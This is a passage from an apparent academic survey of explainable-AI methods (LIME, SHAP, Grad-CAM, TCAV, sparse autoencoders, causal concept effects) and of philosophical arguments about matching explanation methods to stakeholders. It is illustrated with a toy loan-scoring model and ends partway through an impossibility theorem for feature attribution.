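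### LIME

LIME needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, build a simple model g that imitates the original model f near one input, and offer g as the explanation. They choose the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The loss L measures how badly g imitates f, the weight π makes nearby cases count more, and Ω penalises complexity.

For a text, LIME deletes random selections of words, runs the model on each shortened version, and gives each version a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then fits a linear model with at most K words, and the coefficients of those words are the explanation. For an image, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

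In the toy model, we could sample incomes and debts close to the applicant's. As long as both hidden units are active in every sample, the score is exactly x₁ − 2x₂ − 15, so the fitted coefficients are +1 and −2, the same as the gradient. A wider neighbourhood would include people with no spare income or no heavy debt, and the coefficients would then average over regions where the score has different slopes. The result therefore depends on σ, much as integrated gradients depend on the baseline.

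Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that separates messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that, for one message, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. They also describe cases that LIME can't explain. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of image patches won't show why, because the tint is in all of them.

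Lundberg and Lee show that a regression like LIME's can estimate SHAP values if it drops the complexity penalty and uses different weights. This version, called Kernel SHAP, gives the most weight to samples that keep few or nearly all of the features. With four features, a sample that keeps one or three has a weight of 1/4, and a sample that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. Estimating the values this way avoids evaluating every subset of features, which soon becomes impractical because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

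### Grad-CAM

Unlike the methods so far, Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, would give the two lenders different scores for the same applicant. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) start from the *feature maps* of a convolutional network, small grids in which each cell records how strongly the network detects some pattern in one part of the image. They usually use the maps from the last convolutional layer, which they expect to best balance meaningful patterns with spatial detail.

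The method first computes the gradient of a class score yᶜ with respect to every cell of each feature map Aᵏ, and averages it over the map to get a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values:

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one map has a value of 2 in its top-left cell and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of 4 in its bottom-right cell and a weight of −0.25. The weighted sum is 1 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right, so only the top left is highlighted. Software then stretches the grid, which is 14 by 14 in some common networks, to cover the picture.

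We can compare Grad-CAM's maps for the two lenders by treating each hidden unit as a feature map with a single cell and explaining the refusal score, −s. In the first lender's model, spare income is 5 with a weight of −1 and heavy debt is 5 with a weight of +1, so the sum is 0 and the Grad-CAM map is blank. The second model replaces spare income with a shortfall unit, which is at 0, so the sum is 5 and the map highlights its one cell. Grad-CAM therefore does not satisfy implementation invariance. Its map shows a weighted sum of one layer's activations, although it can look as if it shows which parts of the input mattered.

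### Why this class rather than that one

Integrated gradients compares an input with a baseline input, and SHAP compares it with a background set of inputs. Both methods suit an applicant who wants to compare herself with a neighbour or with her own record from last year. Someone who asks why a network called a photograph a zebra rather than a horse needs a method that compares two outcomes for the same input.

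The usual saliency methods explain one class at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues report explaining each class separately, and *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) describes Grad-CAM as answering "Why P?" without comparing P to an alternative. If the maps for "zebra" and "horse" both highlight the legs, the viewer has to work out what separates the two classes.

A direct solution is to attribute the difference between the two class scores. Integrated gradients satisfy the linearity axiom, so if both scores use the same baseline, a feature's attribution for the difference is its attribution for one score minus its attribution for the other. Suppose the legs contribute 4 to both the zebra and horse scores, while the stripes contribute 3 to the zebra score and −2 to the horse score. The legs then contribute 0 to the difference and the stripes contribute 5. The legs drop out because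 they support both classes equally, which is consistent with Lipton's account of contrastive explanation. The explanation now explicitly contrasts two outcomes, although it still implicitly compares the input with the baseline. The same approach works with any method that can explain an arbitrary output, including Grad-CAM, which accepts any differentiable quantity.

*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* also describes two variants of Grad-CAM. Contrast-CAM addresses contrastive questions, and a "counterfactual" version reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight regions that lower the score of the predicted class. The name "counterfactual" overstates what this version does, since it does not produce a changed image or show that the classification would flip without those regions.

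### Testing a concept with TCAV

A saliency map can show that a region of an image mattered without showing which property of the region mattered. It also covers only one image. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) imagine two saliency maps of cats, one with brighter ears than the other, and ask how anyone could use them to judge the importance of ears to the class "cat". Their alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), lets an analyst choose a concept and measure how the model's predictions for a whole class depend on it.

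To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the training data, and in some experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped group, is the *concept activation vector*, v.

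The next step measures how the zebra score responds when the activations move a little in that direction. If a(x) stands for the layer's activations for picture x, and z for the part of the network that turns those activations into the zebra score, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇z(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. The size of the derivative does not affect the score.

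Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues add a significance test. They typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value expected if the direction had no consistent effect. Red for fire engines and Siberian husky for dogsleds were among the concepts that passed.

In the toy model, the relevant layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the refusal score is h₂ − h₁ + 5. The direction of h₂ can be read as "too much debt". The derivative of the refusal score in this direction is 1 for every refused applicant whose h₁ and h₂ are both positive. Since all these derivatives are positive, the TCAV score for this group is also 1. The derivative is 1 even for the man who earns 20 and owes 5, although he does not have heavy debt. TCAV measures whether the output would respond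 to more of a concept, not whether the concept is present.

The method uses activations and gradients to explain a model's internal states. An analyst could look for a direction for "plenty of spare income" in the first lender's model and find h₁. The second lender's model always makes the same decisions, but its hidden layer represents only shortfall and heavy debt. Two applicants with the same debt and spare incomes of 5 and 50 therefore produce identical activations in that layer.

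TCAV also makes an implicit contrast, between pictures of a concept and random pictures, though this compares possible causes rather than outcomes. Kim and colleagues make the contrast explicit with *relative* concept vectors, for which the classifier separates one concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and meshes.

The direction that best detects a concept may not be the direction in which the activations move when more of the concept is present. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) therefore uses two directions for each concept, one for reading it and one for writing it. Suppose that owning a home raises h₁ and h₂ by equal amounts, but h₁ also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. A good detector uses only h₂, and a small step along this reading direction raises the refusal score. A step along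 the writing direction raises h₁ and h₂ equally and leaves the score unchanged. TCAV uses the classifier's direction, so in this case it would report an influence that more home ownership doesn't have. Testing whether a network actually relies on a direction requires experiments on its internal states.

### Concepts nobody chose in advance

With TCAV, analysts can only test the concepts they think of. Automatic concept discovery instead extracts concepts from the activations. Several methods use *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One table lists the concepts as directions, and the other gives the amount of each concept in each image patch.

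For example, three patches might have the activations (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 6). Two directions, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), can reproduce all of them. The first patch contains two units of the first direction, the second contains one unit of each, and the third contains two units of the second direction. A person then looks at the patches that contain the most of each direction and decides what, if anything, that direction represents.

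*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, traces how concept discovery methods developed. An early one, ACE, cuts images into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and passes the groups to TCAV as example sets. It has to crop, pad and resize the segments, which can distort the model's predictions. ICE instead factorises the feature maps of whole images, and CRAFT factorises the activations of square patches. These methods usually use an arbitrary number of concepts, such as 10 in ICE and 25 in ACE and CRAFT.

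Grobrügge and colleagues also address *completeness*, which for concepts means how fully the discovered set explains the model's predictions. Their method builds on an earlier one, MCD, that gives each concept several directions and puts whatever the concepts miss into a remainder. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the class score. A large remainder would mean that the named concepts leave out much of what the model uses.

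### Concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders

A *concept bottleneck model* is trained to base its decisions on a fixed list of concepts. One part predicts the concepts from the input, and a second part makes the decision from them. The toy model would be one if the lender had trained it on records labelled with each person's spare income and heavy debt. A loan officer could then read the decision as 5 points for spare income, minus 5 for heavy debt, minus a constant 5, for a total of minus 5. She could also correct a concept by hand. Setting heavy debt to 0 would raise the score to 0 and grant the loan.

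This approach requires a new model and training data with concept labels. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object in *FaCT* that the part of the model that predicts the concepts remains opaque. A unit labelled "heavy debt" might instead respond to something that tends to accompany it.

*Sparse autoencoders* need no labels. They learn a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has units, and describe each activation vector a with only a few of them:

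u = max(0, Wa + b), â = uV

The rows of V are the directions, the entries of u are the amounts of each direction present, and training adjusts W, b and V so that the reconstruction â is close to a while most entries of u are zero. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) can be written as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or equally well as 5 of the third, which uses only one nonzero entry. If activations often point in that third direction, it is a candidate for a concept that no single unit represents.

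A sparse autoencoder attached to a finished model reconstructs the activations only approximately, and the model does not use the reconstruction. FaCT makes the reconstruction part of the model, so every prediction depends only on the concepts. Its other layers are a special type whose output can be written exactly as a weighted sum of their input. As a result, the concept contributions add up to the class score, and pixel contributions add up to each concept's activation. In one example, the colour yellow contributes 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". FaCT can explain only models built in this way.

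### Choosing the layer and the concepts

Every concept-based method requires the analyst to pick a layer, and the choice can change the result. In the earlier example, the lender refuses both the woman who earns 40 and owes 15 and the man who earns 20 and owes 5. In the hidden layer, moving in the direction of heavy debt raises the refusal score for both, so the TCAV score is 1. In the input layer, the corresponding direction is more debt, which raises the refusal score for the woman but not for the man, because his hidden units are both at zero. The TCAV score is then 0.5. Both scores are correct, but a reader who sees only "importance of debt" can't tell which layer was used.

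The result also depends on the examples chosen to represent the concept. Suppose an analyst collects people with heavy debts, but many of them are well-paid homeowners with a lot of spare income. If they average 13 for h₁ and 11 for h₂, while random applicants average 5 for both, the difference is (8, 6). If the two groups form round clouds of equal spread, the concept vector points in the direction of this difference, which is (0.8, 0.6) at unit length. Along it the refusal score changes by −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, so the TCAV score is 0 and "heavy debt" seems to protect applicants from refusal. Kim and colleagues saw a similar but less drastic effect when they sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to the concept "CEO" and found pinstripes at the top.

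A label can also be more specific than anything the network has learned. In *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) trained a network to classify faces as male or female, then trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from its activations. To locate each concept in a photograph, they covered patches of the image and recorded how the concept's score changed. The classifier's vector for "sideburns" only ever located beards in general, not sideburns specifically. They think the network had learned a general concept of facial hair because finer distinctions would not have helped with its task.

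### Hybrids of concepts, saliency and counterfactuals

These localisation maps combine the two approaches, since each is a saliency map for a concept. So does CAVLI, which Shukla (2025) presents in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* as a combination of TCAV and LIME. It finds the parts of a photograph most closely associated with a concept such as grassland, finds the parts that contribute most to the label "cow", and measures how much they overlap. A large overlap suggests that the classifier depends on the grass, although overlap alone can't rule out that it depends on something else in the same place.

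To compute a concept-level counterfactual, researchers change the amount of a concept in the activations and observe the new output, as Doumanoglou and colleagues do with their concept directions. For the refused applicant, setting heavy debt to 0 and leaving spare income at 5 raises the score to 0, so she would get the loan. This is true of the model's internal states but odd as advice. A real person with those activations could earn 35 and owe 10, so the applicant would have to earn less than she does now to match them. If she only reduced her debt to 10, her spare income would also rise and she would score 5.

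The *causal concept effect*, or CaCE, changes the concept in the input instead. It is the average output when everyone has the concept minus the average output when nobody has it, with everything that doesn't depend on the concept unchanged:

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

The notation "do" means that we set the concept ourselves instead of selecting people who already have it. Suppose one customer has no car loan, earns 40 and owes 10, while another earns 60 and owes 20, of which 5 is a car loan. Both score 5, so car loans seem to make no difference when we compare people with and without them. If we gave the first customer a car loan of 5, so that both had one, his score would fall to −5 and the average of the two scores would be 0. If we instead removed the second customer's loan, so that neither had one, her score would rise to 15 and the average would be 10. The causal concept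 effect is therefore 0 − 10 = −10.

Computing CaCE for photographs requires the same picture with and without the concept. Lucieri and colleagues report that Goyal and colleagues, who proposed the measure, generate such images with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce images with a specified property. If the network also changes other things in the picture, the measured effect will include the effect of those changes. Although CaCE is about concepts, it measures how the model's output depends on its input, and it would be the same for both lenders.

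### The methods side by side

Like the classifications discussed earlier, two surveys do not sort methods by target. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by the kind of explanation they return, whether they explain one case or the whole model, and whether they work on any model. It lists layer-wise relevance propagation as working on any model, even though the method needs the layers of a neural network. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has a category called "object", but it distinguishes explanations of single images, classes and whole models. The table below gives each method's target and the contrast it makes, explicitly or implicitly.

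| Method | Access | Target | Form of output | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual, DiCE | Outputs; gradients can speed up the search | Input-output relation | One or more changed inputs | Actual output against a desired one |
| Counterfactual images from an invertible network | Activations | Input-output relation | Series of images | One class against another |
| Gradient | Gradients | Input-output relation close to one input | Score per feature or pixel | Only with a slightly changed input |
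| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Input-output relation | Score per feature or pixel | Baseline input; also two classes if applied to a difference of scores |
| SHAP | Outputs and background data | Input-output relation; with conditional expectations, also patterns in the data | Score per feature | Average prediction |
| LIME | Outputs | Input-output relation near one input | Short list of weighted words, patches or features | Input with parts removed |
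| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | Internal states of one layer, displayed on the input | Heat map | None, unless applied to a difference of scores |
| TCAV | Activations, gradients and concept examples | Internal states of one layer | Share of a class that responds to a concept | Random examples or a rival concept |
| Concept discovery by factorisation | Activations | Internal states of one layer | Unnamed concepts with example patches | None |
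| Concept bottleneck model | A new model trained with concept labels | Internal states | Amount of each concept and its effect on the decision | None, unless a user changes a concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Internal states of one layer | Short list of active directions | None |
| Concept-level counterfactual | Activations, with the ability to change them | Internal states | Changed concept and new output | Actual activations against changed ones |
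| CaCE | Outputs and a way to alter the concept in the input | Input-output relation | One number per concept | Same inputs with and without the concept |

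## Philosophical arguments for matching the method to the question and the person

Choosing an explanation method takes more than knowing what each one explains. A developer and a refused applicant can look at the same chart of SHAP values, and it may help only one of them. Several philosophers have tried to say what makes a method the right choice, and they disagree about how much depends on the question, the person asking it, and what that person wants to use the answer for.

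### Means and ends

Buchholz gives the most explicit account, building on means-end epistemology, which judges ways of forming beliefs by whether they serve the ends of the person who forms them. In his example, an applicant wants only true beliefs, but she wrongly thinks that a bank refused her because of her low salary. The real cause was two swapped digits on her application. She ought to adopt whatever means would lead her to replace the false belief with the true one.

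For explanations of AI, the principle is that people ought to adopt an instrument, meaning a method of explanation, if and only if it furthers the end determined by a given target and stakeholder. That end is for the stakeholder to have an explanation of the target, which is an aspect of the system. It is therefore a mistake to use an instrument that does not further the end or to reject one that does. Privacy or trade secrets may prevent someone from using a suitable instrument, but Buchholz does not think this makes it any less suitable.

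The more exactly we specify the purpose of an explanation, the fewer methods suit it. Almost any method will do if the request is only to "explain the loan model". If the request is to explain to an applicant who knows no machine learning why her details led to a refusal, we can rule out a list of active directions from a sparse autoencoder. Even then, several methods usually remain, and one method can serve different purposes.

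Buchholz illustrates the scheme with LIME, counterfactual explanations and two methods that write sentences. One, by Hendricks and colleagues, justifies the output of a bird classifier. It might support the label "Western Grebe" by mentioning a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. Each property must appear in the picture and help distinguish the species from similar ones. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, by Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), presents the other method, in which a system that drives a car might explain that it is moving forward because its lane is clear. Buchholz gives the two methods different targets because the bird sentences draw on properties of the picture, while the driving sentences draw on the network's internal attention weights.

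The last row of this table is not Buchholz's. It applies his scheme to TCAV, which he does not discuss.

| Method | Target | Stakeholder | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Predictions in one region of the data | Operators or executors | Local approximation of a complex model |
| Counterfactual explanations | Input-output relation | Decision-subjects | Counterfactual statements |
| Hendricks and colleagues | Input-output relation | Operators or executors | Textual explanations |
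| Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues | Internal states | Operators or executors | Verbalised attention heatmaps |
| TCAV (added here) | Internal states of one layer | Developers or domain experts | Test of a chosen concept's influence |

Buchholz's four rows record what researchers meant to explain, and to whom. They can't show that the researchers chose well, or that nobody else could use the same method. An auditor, for example, can use counterfactuals to look for discrimination, as Wachter and colleagues did when they found that a model's predictions for law students depended on race.

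The principle also leaves open whether a given method serves a given purpose. Showing that it does takes a proof, a test on a model or an experiment with people. Zhong's (2026) *GFGE* is a newer framework in which the question, audience and context guide the choice of method. Zhong similarly concedes that fitting a method into the framework does not establish that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them.

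### What attention shows about internal states

The driving system is a good test of whether a method reaches the target its designers intended. Its controller is a network that predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam images. It gives each region of the image an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then multiplies each region's features by that region's weight and passes on the sum. If the traffic light has a weight of 0.6, the car ahead 0.4 and the sky 0, the sum contains nothing from the sky.

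A second network turns this information into a sentence. In one version, it works directly from the controller's weighted features. In another, it has its own attention weights, and training penalises differences between these and the controller's. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues call both kinds of explanation introspective. They also built a version with no link between the two sets of weights and call its sentences rationalisations.

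Linking the weights generally improved the sentences, but they were scored on how closely they matched explanations written by people. These annotators watched more than 77 hours of video of human drivers and described what the driver was doing and why, as a driving instructor might. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can obtain a human account of what the controller was "thinking". A closer match therefore shows that a sentence resembles an observer's explanation, not that it is true of the controller.

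They also claim only that the attended regions *potentially* influence the output. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) makes the familiar point that heatmaps do not show why a region is important. A controller that attends to the region around a red traffic light could be reacting to brake lights there, while the sentence says that the car is slowing because the light is red. Buchholz's table is right about the intended target, but the attention weights show only part of the internal states, and the sentence may add a reason that the controller never used.

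### Twin models

The two lenders introduced earlier make identical decisions with different hidden units. A closer pair shows that even some methods that look inside can miss such a difference. Call the first lender's model A, and build a twin, model B, that splits heavy debt into two equal halves:

k₁ = k₂ = ½ · max(0, x₂ − 10)

s = h₁ − k₁ − k₂ − 5

For the applicant who earns 40 and owes 15, h₁ is still 5 and k₁ and k₂ are each 2.5, so her score is 5 − 2.5 − 2.5 − 5 = −5, as before. Since k₁ + k₂ equals h₂ for every possible debt, the twins give every input the same score.

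As with the two lenders, a method that depends only on the input-output relation must return the same explanation for both twins if we keep its settings, such as the distance metric, the baseline or the random samples, the same. A represents heavy debt in one unit and B spreads it over two, but no counterfactual, gradient, SHAP value or LIME coefficient can show which arrangement the lender uses.

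Some methods that use a model's internal states still do not reveal the difference. For the refusal score, Grad-CAM adds −5 and +5 in model A, and −5, +2.5 and +2.5 in model B, so it returns a blank map for both. TCAV gives heavy debt a score of 1 in both models, because moving in that direction always raises the refusal score. Both methods compress the internal states into a summary that omits the difference. Reading the activations one by one would reveal the difference, as would an experiment that changed one unit at a time.

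The difference does not matter in practice to the applicant, who would get the same decision from either lender whatever her finances, but it matters to a developer who wants to remove the penalty for heavy debt and needs to know how many units to change. This supports the claim that the choice of method should depend on the target, without assuming anything about what people find helpful.

Input-output explanations can still provide clues about a system's internals. A plot of the score against debt would show the slope changing at 10, which suggests that some unit switches on there, but the plot would be the same for both twins.

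### Why an applicant may not need to look inside

Wachter and colleagues list three things an explanation could do for someone affected by a decision: help her understand why it was reached, give her grounds to contest it, or show her what to change to get a different result. They argue that none of these requires explaining the system's internal logic. They add that conveying a modern network's internal state to a layperson would be extremely hard, because the network may have millions of interacting variables.

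Wachter and colleagues draw their philosophical argument from the theory of knowledge. By a traditional definition, a person S knows a proposition p if p is true, S believes it, and S has a justification for believing it. Some philosophers add a condition called sensitivity, which requires that S would not believe p if p were false. Wachter and colleagues replace "if p were false" with "if q were false", so the condition becomes "If q were false, S would not believe p." They claim that q then explains why S believes p.

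In the loan case, S is the lender's model, p is "this applicant is a bad risk", and q is "she earns less than 45". If she earned 45 or more, the model would not have classed her as a bad risk. The formula does not require income to be connected with risk in the real world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of trusting someone more because they are a Capricorn. We can correctly state what that belief depends on without investigating whether Capricorns are trustworthy.

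For the same reason, a counterfactual need not state a good reason for a decision. Philosophers of action distinguish a motivating reason, the consideration on which someone acted, from a normative reason, a consideration that actually counts in favour of the act. Someone might refuse a loan because of the applicant's star sign, which would be a motivating reason but not a normative one. Buchholz describes counterfactual explanations as providing reasons for a decision, which is true at most in the motivating sense, and even then "reason" is a loose term when the decision-maker is a formula. This matters little to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, since her best argument may be that the decision depended on something irrelevant. If she asks whether the refusal was justified, she also needs evidence about the world.

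It is also unclear how much a single counterfactual explains. Buijsman describes the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation needs a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the effect. The generalisation must be right about the actual case and at least one different case. Buijsman points out that a typical counterfactual explanation supplies the different case but no generalisation.

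An applicant who is told only "You would have got the loan if you had earned 45" cannot work out what would happen if she also paid off some of her debt. She could work it out from the generalisation that, near her case, the score is x₁ − 2x₂ − 15. Each thousand pounds she repays lowers the income she needs by two thousand, so with a debt of 14 she would need to earn only 43.

On Woodward's account, the linear model that LIME fits could explain her refusal better than a counterfactual, as long as the model is accurate and includes the constant term. Buchholz's table reserves LIME for the lender's staff and counterfactuals for the applicant. That division may suit their different backgrounds, but it does not follow from the target, because both methods describe how the output depends on the input. A set of varied counterfactuals falls between a single counterfactual and a linear model, since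 a reader can try to infer the general pattern from the examples.

### Questions by role

Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". For Zednik, these are elements the person can cite to explain other parts of the process or the output. The same system can therefore be opaque to one person and transparent to another, and knowing the value of every weight may not help someone who needs a different kind of element.

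Zednik sorts these elements using a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr developed to explain how minds and brains process information. *What*-questions are about which output the system gives for which input. *Why*-questions are about how this behaviour corresponds to regularities in the world. *How*- and *where*-questions are about the internal process that produces the output. The answers to the *what*- and *why*-questions are the same for the twin models, but the models represent heavy debt in different places.

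Zednik assigns the questions by role. A bank teller who enters data mostly needs to know what the system does, including the format for a date of birth. A colleague in the back office has to know that an output of 0.794 means a relatively high risk, which Zednik counts as part of a *why*-question. Examiners and decision-subjects also ask *why*. Examiners, for example, may need to find out whether the system has linked a foreign birthplace with high risk. Only the developers need to know about the variables between input and output. Zednik concludes that, for many people, making a system transparent means looking at its environment instead of inside it.

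Wachter and colleagues agree with Zednik that applicants need not see inside the model, but they differ on what applicants need instead. A full answer to Zednik's *why*-question would show whether the model's treatment of low income reflects a real connection between low income and default. Counterfactual explanations omit this by design. Zednik also argues that applicants have no claim to an account of the internal processing because they own their data, while the provider owns the data structures. This argument concerns what a company owes people, so it doesn't show that an internal explanation would be any less informative.

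Zednik's discussion of heatmaps shows that one method can serve several roles. If a risk score looks wrong, an operator can use a heatmap to check the inputs that mattered most, such as a badly formatted date of birth, before those that mattered less, such as a misspelt surname. A developer can use one to find parts of the input that the system could ignore. Heatmaps can also answer *why*-questions when the highlighted pixels form something recognisable. Zednik recalls a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds, which would have been relevant to both the officer deciding whether to fire and a court investigating the attack.

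Buchholz objects that a person's role cannot fully determine which explanation suits them, because one person may ask about different targets, like his applicant who is also curious about how the model works. Zednik could reply that he is concerned with what people need to know to perform their roles, and an applicant can perform hers without satisfying her curiosity. An auditor is a harder case for him, because her role itself may require her to ask about different targets. She may have to check whether the lender's decisions treat similar applicants alike, which concerns the input-output relation, and then whether a repair to one part of the model has removed the cause of a problem, which concerns internal states.

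The reverse problem arises when one person has several roles, like a doctor who helped to build a diagnostic system and now uses it. No single explanation may then suit the doctor in every role. Buchholz recommends analysing each goal separately, which in practice means matching the method to the task the doctor is doing.

Preece and colleagues suggest combining explanations into one object with three linked layers that people can open as needed. The traceability layer connects the explanation to the model's internal states, mainly for developers and researchers. The justification layer relates input features to the output in meaningful terms, for developers and users. The assurance layer refers to the policies or standards that the system must meet, for users and people concerned with ethics. For a wildlife monitor that labels a picture "gorilla", the layers would hold, respectively, a saliency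 map, notes on which gorilla features the map highlights, and counterfactual examples showing that the system does not mistake images of humans for gorillas.

Layering explanations suits people with several roles, but the first layer in the example is weak. A saliency map made from input gradients, for instance, cannot trace what happened inside the model. Adding layers also has risks. Preece and colleagues warn that detailed explanations of a system's inner workings may overwhelm recipients, and that a convincing explanation can encourage confirmation bias unless it comes with counterfactual cases.

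These schemes have no separate role for domain experts, who may need a kind of explanation that neither a score nor a heatmap provides. Buijsman discusses the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that knowing which indicators a system uses helps people weigh its output against human judgement. If a doctor and a system reach the same diagnosis from different indicators, each diagnosis supports the other. Buijsman replies that knowing the indicators helps less when the doctor and the system use the same ones and disagree. People usually settle such disputes by asking each other for reasons, and a list of input features is a poor substitute. A concept-based explanation might help more by naming the property that the system responded to in a scan, provided the name is accurate.

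### Goals and ultimate aims

Buchholz completes his scheme by adding a goal, so that we use an instrument to explain a target to a stakeholder for some further purpose. To choose an instrument, we first ask which explanation would serve the goal, and then which method would produce that explanation for that stakeholder.

By this test, he considers counterfactual explanations suitable for contesting a decision but, following Karimi and colleagues on causal recourse, unsuitable for advice about the future. "Unsuitable" is too strong as a general rule, though. If the toy applicant can pay off 2,500 pounds without reducing her income, the counterfactual gives her correct advice, but it doesn't show whether she can do so.

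Buchholz is also sceptical that LIME increases users' trust, because someone who can click through an interface may not know enough mathematics to understand a local approximation. He suggests that simple sentences might work better. However, LIME can present its result as a short list of words, which takes little mathematics to read, so his doubts need to be tested in experiments with users.

Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, objects that naming a target and a stakeholder identifies only the *proximate* aim of an explanation. He takes the term from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who explained a warbler's migration by a cold air mass, its proximate cause, and by the lack of food in winter, one of its ultimate causes. In a hospital, the proximate aim may be to explain a model, while the ultimate aim is to use the most reliable treatment with the patient's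 consent, or to save lives. Boge cites a conference at which all but one of the audience chose a human surgeon with a 15 per cent chance of the patient dying over a robot whose workings nobody could explain but which had a 2 per cent chance.

When a hiring system has ranked a Black woman last, the ultimate aim of seeking an explanation may be to establish who is responsible. Boge argues that in sciences other than computer science, the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomenon under study, such as the shape of a protein, rather than the model. He concludes that ultimate aims depend more on the context in which people use a system than on the individual stakeholder.

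Buchholz's goal leaves room for such aims, so Boge's objection applies mainly to the simpler scheme that omits the goal. His claim about context fits some cases better than others. Doctors and patients usually both want the patient to recover, but a lender and an applicant in the same transaction may want opposite things from an explanation. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects instead that matching methods to what people need to know neglects social and normative values. An applicant may learn exactly how her postcode affected her score and still want to argue that it should not have counted.

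Because Buchholz's principle takes goals into account, it needs faithfulness as a separate requirement to exclude misleading explanations. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues say that rationalisations can help people accept a self-driving car, even though they are less helpful for understanding what causes its behaviour. If acceptance is the goal, a reassuring falsehood could be an effective means to it. Buchholz could reply that the goal has to be reached by explaining the chosen target, and that a false sentence about the controller explains nothing. But he deliberately uses "explanation" for whatever explanation methods produce, whether or not it meets any philosophical standard, so his definition does not exclude the falsehood.

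## What can be proved about each method

Mathematical proof can settle some disputes about explanations without testing a model or asking people what they understood. For example, a loan applicant who sees a high score for income will probably conclude that earning more would help her, and a proof can show whether that conclusion follows. Most of the results show that a popular kind of explanation doesn't support the conclusions people want to draw from it, unless the model is simple or the lender supplies more information.

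### Feature attributions and the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who has the attributions for one input and wants to know how the model would respond if one feature changed. Its main theorem covers every saliency method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. As before, completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus its baseline average. A method is *linear*, in the paper's sense, if for any additive model f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p) it gives feature j the same score as it would for fⱼ alone.

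The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is normally true of a black image or a person with no income. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a wide choice of piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Reasonably large networks built from max(0, ·) units meet this second condition.

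Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. She might want to decide between "raising income raises the score" and "raising income lowers it", using some rule that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, that she keeps it. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the second is true, that she rejects the first. If she ignored the attributions and rejected with probability p, she would have a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. For complete and linear methods, every possible rule satisfies

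specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so in the worst case she can't do better than guessing.

To prove this, it is enough to find two models with identical attributions and opposite behaviour near the input. Any rule has to treat them alike. If it rejects with probability q for both, its specificity is at most 1 − q and its sensitivity at most q. Additive models supply such pairs, because completeness and linearity together force the score of feature j to be

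fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

where Xⱼ comes from the baseline. This formula contains the value of fⱼ at the input and its average over the baseline, but not its slope at the input.

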